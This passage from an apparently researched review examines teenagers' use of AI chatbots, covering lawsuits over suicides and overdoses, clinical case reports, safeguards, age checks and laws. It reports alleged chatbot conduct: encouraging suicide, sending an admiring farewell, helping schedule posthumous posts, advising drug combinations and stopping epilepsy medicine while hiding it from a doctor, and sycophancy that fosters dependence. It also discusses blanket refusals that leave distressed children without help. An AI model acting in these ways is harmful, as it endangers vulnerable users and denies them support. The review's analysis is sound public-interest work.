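Berkane and colleagues explain this gap, like the one over sexual content, by what parents notice. Parents can see hours of late-night use without reading the chats, so they raise dependence nearly as often as teenagers do, but they can't see emotional support that way. Loneliness was prominent in the teenagers' posts but largely absent from what parents wrote. Teenagers also worried about chatbots promoting unrealistic body standards, which no parent mentioned.

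The comparison has weaknesses. The parents and teenagers came from different families, and the parents' 5% represents only seven posts. Some parents may know that a chatbot comforts their child but post only about problems. Many were also writing about young children. The percentages for teenagers are also hard to interpret, because any post that named a companion app counted towards the total, even a complaint that the app was down.

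Other evidence also suggests that parents miss much of their children's chatbot use. Parents named general-purpose chatbots about as often as teenagers did, but companion apps only half as often. In a survey of more than 2,000 US middle-school pupils, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein found that children used chatbots "for reasons they would not share with their parents and teachers", according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026).

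The parents most often responded by restricting access (39% of posts) or supervising the child (37%), mostly by reading chats or catching late-night use. About a third described talking to the child about rules or risks. Reading the chats can uncover sexual messages, but one parent knew that her daughter was deleting conversations. Asking a child what they get from a chatbot seems more likely to reveal that it has become their main source of comfort, which a parent needs to know before taking it away.

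### The case for outside access

Researchers outside the companies must rely on chats that people volunteered, posts they chose to write, or conversations quoted in court filings after something went badly wrong. A company can draw a random sample of all its users, which would remove most of these problems. But the company decides which signs to count, how to define them and whether to publish the results. The 23-fold gap in McBain and colleagues' results shows how much such decisions can affect the findings.

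Better reporting by companies would help even without access to the conversations themselves. McBain and colleagues recommend separate figures for crises, requests for clinical help, and wider emotional or personal conversations. For each category, a company could report the share of users and of messages, a breakdown by age, and the error rates of the classifier used to identify them.

Outsiders would still need to check the figures. If 0.05% of messages show suicidal thinking, a random sample of 10,000 will contain only about five such messages, so researchers would need a large sample of flagged messages to count false alarms and a much larger one of unflagged messages to estimate how many cases the system missed. Companies may struggle to do this themselves. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up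 with the disturbing messages.

Privacy is the best argument against access to real conversations. Removing a girl's name from a chat does little to protect her if she has described her school, her illness and her family. Berkane and colleagues withheld the text of even public posts, which are less sensitive than private chats, partly because a labelled collection would make it easier to profile individual adolescents.

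Researchers could answer many questions without the chats leaving a secure system. They could send in their definitions and software and receive only totals for large groups, while a few vetted clinicians read a sample there to check the labels. To link conversations to later health, researchers would need teenagers to agree to share data on both, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused. The arrangement should also guarantee researchers' right to publish, because otherwise the company would still choose which results the public sees.

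## Deaths, case reports and lawsuits

Lawsuits over deaths have made public some of the chatbot conversations that researchers can't get from companies. These records can be detailed, but a complaint gives only one side's account. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided after a trial whether a chatbot caused a young person's death.

### Sewell Setzer III

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who used Character.AI, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that October. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into sexualised conversations (ABA Journal, *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*) and that he had become emotionally dependent on a character inspired by *Game of Thrones* (Dawn). She also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders. Both founders had worked at Google before starting the company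 and later returned there (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*).

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US, covered its chatbots' output. The judge rejected this argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. The ruling therefore helped later families sue but did not establish what happened to Sewell.

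In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News. They did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That period ended in April, and neither side appears to have reopened the case. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so the agreement is weak evidence about what caused the death of Garcia's son.

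### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in spring 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, in the first suit of its kind against the company. They allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and isolated him from his loved ones when he disclosed mental health problems. They also allege that OpenAI failed to intervene even though its systems detected how serious the conversations were. Those systems had flagged 377 messages as self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025).

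OpenAI responded in November that Adam's death was "not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

Both numbers could be accurate. In the *Fake Friend* tests, ChatGPT typically gave a warning and then supplied the dangerous plan, so we can learn little from a count of referrals to help about the replies in between. Adam's history makes it more likely that he would have been in danger even without ChatGPT, but it also made him the kind of user for whom a bad reply was most dangerous.

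Booth (2025), in *USA*, reports that OpenAI also blamed Adam's "misuse" of the chatbot. Its terms of use bar teenagers without a parent's consent and bar anyone from using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that the company called some of this use "unforeseeable". That claim is hard to accept because a month earlier OpenAI had published estimates implying that more than a million people a week showed signs of suicidal planning in ChatGPT. A rule against such conversations also can't be expected to stop a 16-year-old in crisis.

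Another of its defences relies on Section 230, a US law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. Whether the law also protects a company whose own software generated the text could affect every case of this kind.

OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted only selected parts of Adam's chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, which keeps them from the public. In December 2025 the family chose to keep only some of them sealed. If the court releases the rest, outsiders may be able to check both sides' accounts.

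### The coordinated cases

In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and one teenager, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, who had turned to ChatGPT for help. Four of the seven had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the suits claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

In February 2026, a California judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raine and Lacey suits. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lawyers to lead the families'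 side. The court does not appear to have set a trial date or ruled on whether the claims are true.

The group had grown to 33 suits by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families will probably have to rely on negligence and prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks people to reserve judgment until the facts emerge in court.

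### Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family sued OpenAI in San Francisco that October. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023, when he was no older than 13. The family alleges that after he mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas about life without prompting. In late March he asked it whether he should kill himself. The family alleges that ChatGPT did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, that it romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers, and that it later helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death.

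Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, describes Mathias as a healthy boy with no history of mental health problems and says police found no family or emotional cause for his death. If this is right, OpenAI can't cite earlier suicidal thoughts as it did in Adam's case. But teenagers can hide depression from their families, so the lack of a recorded history doesn't rule it out.

Many 15-year-olds could safely discuss Stoicism and death with a chatbot. The more serious allegation is that ChatGPT continued the conversation after a child had asked directly whether to end his life. In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT generally responded well to a single explicit message about suicide. If the family's account is accurate, that safeguard failed in a real conversation that had lasted weeks.

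OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of the earlier suits, from ChatGPT in February 2026, so Mathias's conversations in March and April must have involved a newer model. They also took place months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. No detailed answer from OpenAI to this suit appears to be public yet.

### Drugs and medicines

Sam Nelson died of a drug overdose in 2025, aged 19. His mother and stepfather allege that ChatGPT advised him on using drugs and wrongly told him that two substances were safe to take together. His mother knew he used ChatGPT for homework but not that he asked it about drugs. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the version he used is no longer available, according to CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT*.

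Some facts are easier to check in such a case than in a suicide. A toxicologist can judge whether the advice was wrong, and laboratory tests can show what he took. But he might still have taken the same drugs if he had not asked anyone.

The parents of an older user, 31-year-old Bowen Wan, allege that ChatGPT helped her stop her epilepsy medicine and advised her to hide this from her doctor. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that a test after her death found the medicine below the laboratory's stated range. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. People who take their medicine can also die this way, so even a clear transcript and a blood test leave some doubt about whether taking it would have prevented her death.

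### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) summarises eight more suits, filed on 14 October by the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight states use the same outside lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so their allegations should not count as eight independent investigations.

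| Subject | What the eight states allege | Evidence that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety statements | OpenAI made unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe, some of them to parents, and gave its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+ | Test results and staff warnings from the time of each claim |
| Medical advice | ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, although OpenAI presents it as trustworthy | Clinicians' grades for a random sample of real health answers |
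| Dependence | OpenAI uses sycophancy and imitated emotion to increase use and build dependence | The company's own comparisons of different versions |
| Children's data | OpenAI collects and uses children's data without proper consent or adequate age checks | Records of what it knew about users' ages |

The complaints also cover violence, suicide, delusions and the behaviour of OpenAI's autonomous agents.

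The main charge is that OpenAI misled the public. To prove deception, a state usually has to show that a claim was likely to mislead people, which is easier than proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The states could therefore win without establishing whether ChatGPT caused the deaths, which is the question that matters most to the families. They could also lose because OpenAI worded its claims carefully, even if the chatbot had harmed people.

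A day before the eight suits, a mother and her two children filed *Doe v. OpenAI*, a proposed class action over children's data, in federal court in California. They seek to sue on behalf of many others in the same position. The suit is about how OpenAI obtained the data, so it does not depend on anyone having become ill.

The states' claims resemble those they had brought against Meta over teenagers' use of social media, which Meta settled in August 2026.

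### Clinical case reports

Doctors have also published accounts of patients who became ill, or more ill, while using chatbots. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviews 35 sources. Its abstract calls them 35 reported instances, but they include surveys and opinion articles as well as case reports, so 35 is not a count of patients.

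The most informative report on a young person describes a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis. He spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah and believed that only Noah understood him. The chatbot endorsed his fear of medication and encouraged him not to take it. His illness seemed to resist treatment, but he improved after his doctors gave him a long-acting injection, taught him about psychosis, helped him use chatbots more safely and rebuilt his contact with other people.

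His doctors observed his symptoms and recovery. Because the injection removed the need to take tablets, his improvement suggests that the medicine could work and that missed doses were a large part of the problem. It is less clear that the chatbot led him to miss them, because many people with psychosis stop their medication without encouragement. The doctors also changed several things at once, so his recovery doesn't show how much safer chatbot use helped.

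Lack of sleep and drug use complicate other cases. A 26-year-old woman came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative after about two sleepless nights of intensive chatbot use. The chatbot had assured her she wasn't crazy. She was also taking stimulants, and both stimulants and lack of sleep can cause psychosis. Her symptoms returned when she kept using AI, but by then she had stopped her medication.

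A larger case series from the records of a psychiatric service found 38 patients, with a median age of 28, whose chatbot use was associated with new or worse symptoms. Delusions were the most common, followed by others that included self-harm, mania and eating disorders. Clinicians recorded these links during ordinary care, so the cases are less selective than those in news stories. However, nobody systematically measured how much the patients had used chatbots, and the researchers could not establish whether chatbot use caused the symptoms.

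On eating disorders, Abesadze and colleagues cite a chatbot character that encouraged severe dieting and had about 14,000 users, whom they describe as adolescents. The figure is a count of people who engaged with the character, and most of them may not have followed its advice.

The same person can also appear in several kinds of evidence, so adding up lawsuits, news reports and case series is likely to count some people two or three times. One case series describes three autistic males aged 14, 17 and 30, and the 14-year-old's intense attachment to a chatbot ended in suicide. His case resembles Sewell Setzer's, although the review does not name him. In another source in the review, which covers 36 cases from the media, severe outcomes were disproportionately common among adolescents. That may only reflect what journalists choose to cover, because a teenager's death attracts more attention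 than a middle-aged man's.

### How many deaths would happen anyway

Millions of teenagers use chatbots, so some who die by suicide will have used one recently even if chatbots have no effect on suicide. A rough calculation shows how many. Suppose there are 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17 and 6 in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, which makes 1,260 deaths a year. These round figures are illustrative but close to recent US statistics. Suppose also that chatbots neither cause nor prevent suicides, and that teenagers who die by suicide are as likely as other teenagers to have used them.

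| Group | Share of teenagers | Expected suicides a year if chatbots have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Have ever used a chatbot | 64% | 806 |
| Use one daily | 28% | 353 |
| Have asked one for help with sadness or worry | 16% | 202 |

The first two shares come from Pew's survey, and the third is implied by RAND's. The last assumption is too cautious for the third group, because distressed teenagers are more likely to turn to chatbots. If 35% of those who died had asked a chatbot about their feelings, as the Ontario figures imply for distressed students, the number would be 441.

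The 33 coordinated suits are far fewer than this, and they include adults and people who survived. The number of known cases is therefore not evidence either way about whether chatbots have raised the suicide rate. If daily use raised the risk by 10%, it would cause about 35 extra deaths a year. A total of 1,260 can vary by about 70 in either direction by chance, so national statistics would probably not reveal that increase, or a decrease of the same size if chatbots prevented deaths.

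By this calculation, many teenagers who die will have used a chatbot, but that doesn't excuse what a chatbot wrote to them. If ChatGPT did help a 15-year-old prepare posts for after his death, that was a failure regardless of how many teenagers would have died anyway.

### What a case can prove

A complete transcript can show the order of messages, what the user disclosed, and whether a safeguard worked. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes the admiring farewell that ChatGPT sent Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old, after he told it on the morning of his death that it was time to end his life. If the quotation is accurate, it is enough, without a survey or experiment, to show that the chatbot responded wrongly.

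The transcript can't show what Zane would have done if the chatbot had urged him to call someone. He might have called, closed the app or died anyway. The transcript also leaves out anything he didn't type to the chatbot, including any conversations with friends, family or doctors.

Courts and scientists deal with this uncertainty differently. A civil court asks whether the company's conduct more likely than not contributed substantially to one person's death. It can consider the transcript, the person's history and testimony from people who knew them. Scientists usually ask whether deaths are more common among people who use chatbots than among similar people who don't, which they can't determine from a single case.

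The two can reach different answers without either being wrong. Suppose again that daily use raises the risk of suicide by 10%. Chatbots would then account for 35 of about 388 deaths among daily users, so with no other information, the probability that a chatbot caused any one of them would be about 9%. Statistics alone would put that probability above 50% only if daily use more than doubled the risk. A family would therefore need evidence from the conversations, such as messages showing that a boy had decided to tell his mother and changed his mind after the chatbot advised against it. With such evidence, a jury could be right to find that a chatbot contributed to his death, even if chatbots had prevented as many suicides among other teenagers as they had caused and the overall rate hadn't changed.

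## Evidence on safeguards, age limits and laws

Companies have added many safeguards for young users, and legislators have begun to require them, but there is little evidence on how well they work. In the 100 studies that Saha and colleagues reviewed, most safeguards were only proposals. Researchers had built a few and evaluated even fewer, and their evaluations often measured technical performance rather than protection from harm. For example, a filter could do well on test messages but fail to protect teenagers who reword theirs to get around it.

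### Crisis detection and hotlines

Most chatbot companies try to detect signs of suicidal thinking and direct the user to a crisis line. Zuromski and colleagues cite a test of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources but often got the details wrong. In another study, only 4% of replies to questions about suicide contained advice based on prevention research, perhaps because developers had made the chatbots too cautious.

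Even an accurate referral may not help much. Crisis text services staffed by people reduce distress in the short term, but there isn't enough evidence that they reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour in young people. Zuromski and colleagues also found no research on whether young people use the hotlines that chatbots suggest. In the study of adults in crisis, none reported using a hotline, and some found the referral itself distressing.

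People may avoid hotlines because they fear being sent to hospital, feel ashamed or, if they are young, worry that their parents will find out. Zuromski and colleagues suggest testing whether a chatbot could ask what is stopping the user and respond to that worry. Similar methods have shown promise outside chatbots. Zuromski and colleagues also suggest a "warm handoff", in which the chatbot connects the user directly to a human counsellor. Some companies already let users contact a hotline from within the chat. They could count how many users do this, but they have not published the figures.

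### Refusing, referring or rewriting

In autumn 2025 Meta blocked its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and inappropriate romance with teenagers, and had them point to expert resources instead, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. This should prevent some dangerous advice, but people who work with vulnerable children think refusing to discuss these subjects can also do harm.

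Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, interviewed 19 US practitioners, including social workers, therapists and psychologists. They showed each practitioner two or three invented messages from children in vulnerable situations, with two real chatbot replies to each message. The practitioners saw a chatbot's refusal as a missed opportunity. One warned that a child who has always felt alone may conclude there is no point in asking anyone for help.

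In one scenario, a 14-year-old asked for gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. Practitioners criticised a reply that only helped with the gift and praised one that flagged the age difference as a concern. But one practitioner thought the child would never call a sexual assault hotline, even if a reply recommended it, because the hotline's name implies violence and the child might not see the relationship as violent.

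Most practitioners wanted chatbots to ask about the child's situation before giving advice, and to direct the child to someone who could help. They disagreed about who that should be. In one scenario, a practitioner approved of a reply that sent the child to their mother, while another thought this could be very dangerous.

The interviews are good evidence that a test shouldn't automatically count a refusal as safe. They can't show how often chatbots reply badly, because the researchers chose pairs of replies that differed, and each conversation had only one message from the child. They also don't show what real children would do after reading the replies. Most of the researchers work at Microsoft, which sells its own chatbot.

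A company can train a model to leave out the dangerous part of an answer instead of refusing entirely, or have a second model rewrite an unsafe draft. OpenAI described a version of the first approach, "safe completions", in 2025. It reported that failures were less severe and answers more helpful than with training that taught the model either to comply or to refuse. Those tests did not focus on distressed teenagers. Rewriting works only if the software detects the problem, and even the best moderation systems miss many risky exchanges.

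### Parental controls and alerts

Parents who link their account to a teenager's ChatGPT account can manage some settings and receive notifications in high-risk situations (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*). The controls do not help a teenager whose parents never link an account, or who opens a second, unlinked account.

Alerts also produce false alarms. Suppose a million teenagers have linked accounts, and 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which was OpenAI's 2025 estimate for users of all ages. A detector that caught 87% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 1,300 correct alerts and 10,000 false ones. Staff could remove many of the false alarms by reading the chats first, but that would delay alerts when a child may be in danger and let strangers read private conversations.

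A correct alert could save a life if it reaches a caring parent. Cha and colleagues suggest that it could also put a child in more danger if the parent is the person hurting them. Zuromski and colleagues note that research has not adequately addressed how a chatbot could recognise such cases.

Alerts could also discourage teenagers from disclosing anything, since privacy is one reason they use chatbots. A girl who learns that ChatGPT may contact her mother could stop mentioning suicide, or move to an app with no safeguards. Cha and colleagues cite research in which adolescents were less willing to consult a doctor when they doubted the visit would stay confidential. If the same is true of chatbots, an alert system could look successful because it sends few alerts, even though it sends few because teenagers have stopped confiding.

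A reasonable compromise is to alert parents only about serious and immediate danger, and to tell the teenager beforehand what would trigger an alert. Letting teenagers choose who receives the alert may also help, because a teenager who could name an aunt or a school counsellor might be more willing to keep talking. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature lets users nominate an adult to be notified if its system detects a risk of self-harm. Companies could test this approach by offering the choice to a random half of teenage users and comparing how many in each group disclose suicidal thoughts and how many get help.

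### Age prediction

Separate rules for teenagers work only if the company knows which users are teenagers. If age prediction misclassifies a child as an adult, the child loses the protections. It can also misclassify adults as children, so a 22-year-old may lose access to frank information about sex, or have to submit a face scan or identity document to get it back.

Reducing one error usually increases the other. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 100,000 of them under 18. These error rates are invented:

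| Setting | Children treated as adults | Adults treated as children |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: misses 10% of children, wrongly flags 5% of adults | 10,000 | 45,000 |
| Strict: misses 5% of children, wrongly flags 12% of adults | 5,000 | 108,000 |

The strict setting protects 5,000 more children but restricts 63,000 more adults. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how easily adults can correct the mistake. O'Leary's description of OpenAI's system includes neither error rate, so parents can't tell from it how many teenagers get the adult version.

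California is also introducing an age signal from the user's device. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operating systems will have to ask for the user's age during account setup, then pass an age bracket to app developers. This should stop children from giving a different age to each app. But the signal will be wrong if the child lied during setup or is using an older sibling's phone, and it may not reach a chatbot opened in a web browser. For those cases, the state's proposed rules permit face scans, identity documents and cryptographic checks, but not self-declared ages.

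### Rules for teenagers, memory and break reminders

OpenAI's Under-18 Principles, part of the document that sets out how its models should behave, prohibit romantic engagement, encouraging emotional dependence and claiming to be human. In SAFE-Teen's simulations, a system prompt based on these principles substantially reduced failures, but not those involving indirect signs of suicide risk.

Memory is harder to regulate because it can both protect and harm. California's new law will require companies to turn off memory of past conversations by default for children. This could reduce attachment and perhaps sycophancy, since models wrongly agreed with users more often when they had a profile of them. But O'Leary argues that memory helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns. Without memory, a chatbot can't connect a boy's sleeplessness last week with his hopelessness today. If the law allows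 it, a company could keep a short record of warning signs but leave out the personal details that make a character seem like an old friend.

Break reminders seem unlikely to have much effect at the intervals current laws require. California and New York require a reminder after three hours of continuous use, but OpenAI's figures suggest that very few teenagers use ChatGPT for that long without stopping. The reminder may reach some of the most dependent users, but they can dismiss it. Character.AI notified users under 18 after one hour. Neugnot-Cerioli argues for considering reminders and time limits together with a chatbot's personality and style of validation. A character that begs the user to stay could easily undermine a notice suggesting a break.

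### Ending chat for under-18s

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Before the cutoff, it limited their chat to two hours a day and then reduced the limit. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making videos and stories.

The ban removes the product's main risk for every teenager the company identifies as one. It does not stop teenagers from passing as adults or switching to other companion apps, some of which have weaker protections. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to know what the teenagers did instead, and whether they slept more, saw more of their friends or felt worse.

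Losing a companion chatbot can be painful. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, the communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed its users. Some mourned the chatbot as if a person had died, while others tried to recreate it on another service. Replika's users also expressed grief when the company removed erotic role-play. These studies did not focus on minors, so it is unclear how a 15-year-old would react. Still, they suggest that a company should give notice, reduce access gradually and offer human support, particularly if it has encouraged users to see the chatbot as a friend. Grief does not show that a chatbot was good for the user, because people can also grieve for something that was harming them.

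### What Australia's regulator found

In October 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, required four AI companion companies to describe the safeguards they had in place over the previous three months. It published the results in March 2026 as *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

| | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust age checks | No | No | No | No |
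| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages | Yes | No | No | No (did not look for it) |
| Staff responsible for safety | 37 | 6.5 | None dedicated | None dedicated |
| Later change in Australia | Added age checks and removed chat for under-18s | Ended free access | Promised more age checks | Withdrew |

Chai also took no action against users it found to be below its minimum age. Until it left Australia, Chub AI told some users that the law restricted certain content there and suggested using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

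The companies gave these answers themselves, and eSafety did not check how the chatbots behaved. Companies have reason to make themselves look good, so their admissions are more convincing than their claims of good practice. For instance, Character.AI said it referred users to help, but its answer doesn't show how often it did so when it should have.

The changes suggest that a regulator's questions can have some effect, but it is unclear how much eSafety's questions contributed, because Character.AI was also facing lawsuits and a US inquiry when it announced its ban later in October 2025. Chai's subscription keeps out children who can't pay, but it doesn't check anyone's age.

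### The rules in December 2026

| Place | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Have a protocol for suicidal users; disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled; for known minors, give break reminders and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit content | In force since January 2026 |
| California, SB 1119 (Adam's Law) | Determine users' ages or protect everyone as a child; assess risks; set protective defaults; undergo audits | Signed in September 2026; most duties start in July 2027 |
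| New York | Detect signs of suicidal thinking and refer users to crisis services; remind users of all ages that a companion is not human | In force since November 2025 |
| Australia, Age-Restricted Material Codes | Check that users are adults before giving them sexually explicit, very violent or self-harm material; provide crisis information | Applied to companion chatbots since March 2026 |
| European Union, AI Act | Tell people they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious; do not exploit vulnerabilities due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm | Disclosure since August 2026; ban on exploitation since February 2025 |
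| United Kingdom | Apply the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots | Plan announced in February 2026 |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for legislators, explains that SB 243's rule on sexual content covers only sexually explicit images and statements that tell a minor to engage in sexual conduct. A chatbot could therefore pursue a romance with a 14-year-old in text without clearly breaking the rule. SB 243's rules for minors also apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out whether users are minors.

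Adam's Law, which California named after Adam Raine, closes both gaps. Companies will have to take reasonable measures to prevent romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates children from friends and family, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Families will be able to sue over some violations. The law may also cover general-purpose chatbots, because its definition of a companion includes any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations.

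Accounts of the California law's rule on alerts differ. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Eichen and Leong, who are lawyers, read the law as letting companies choose, when a threat is credible and imminent, between notifying a linked parent and giving the child a direct route to a crisis line. On that reading, a company could avoid alerting a parent it had reason to think was dangerous.

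It is too early to measure the effect of most of these laws. Companies covered by SB 243 do not have to send their first annual reports to California's Office of Suicide Prevention until July 2027. In Australia, a company that breaches a direction to comply with the codes can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million, according to eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online*. Within about two months of the codes taking effect, the regulator had issued a direction to a "nudify" service, which makes fake nude images, rather than to a companion chatbot (eSafety (2026)).

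UTS (2026) reports that the UK opened a consultation in March 2026 on stronger age checks and limits on risky chatbot features. In the US, O'Leary still described an "absence of federal action" at the end of August 2026. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. Some states have gone further than Congress. Colorado, for example, passed a law in 2026 that requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public.

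### Should companion chatbots be closed to minors?

The American Psychological Association published two health advisories in 2025. The first, on AI and adolescents, calls for healthy boundaries around simulated relationships, protection of young people's data and accurate health information. The second advises people not to substitute chatbots or wellness apps for care from a qualified professional, and encourages clinicians to ask patients about their chatbot use. This advice draws on expert judgement as well as research, much of it in adults.

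Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use companion chatbots. It sponsored a 2025 California bill that would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or have sexually explicit interactions with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill but said he wanted a law that let young people use AI safely. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent.

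The case for banning minors from companion chatbots is that the chatbots have repeatedly failed in simulated emergencies and sexual conversations, and there is little evidence that minors gain lasting benefits from them. A company can also enforce a ban more easily than it can make every character safe. Adam's Law may push companies to adopt bans, since those that identify and exclude children avoid most of its duties.

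Opponents reply that a ban would remove support from some teenagers who have no one else to talk to. Some practitioners in Cha and colleagues' study thought a chatbot was better than no help at all. Zuromski and colleagues cite a survey of adult students who used a companion chatbot, in which 3% said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Such reports can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, but they are a reason to provide other support if a ban is introduced. Enforcing a ban would also require age checks on adults, and some teenagers would move to apps that don't comply with the law.

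A ban on AI companions would also miss much of the health advice that chatbots give to children. eSafety reports that in a survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 8% had ever used an AI companion, while about 16% had asked a companion or assistant for advice about their mental health or wellbeing. Many of those who asked for advice must have used a general-purpose assistant, which the ban would not cover. The case for a ban is strongest for products that play a romantic partner or a devoted friend. Extending the ban to every chatbot that can hold a friendly conversation would also take away homework help and health information, for which the evidence of harm is much weaker.
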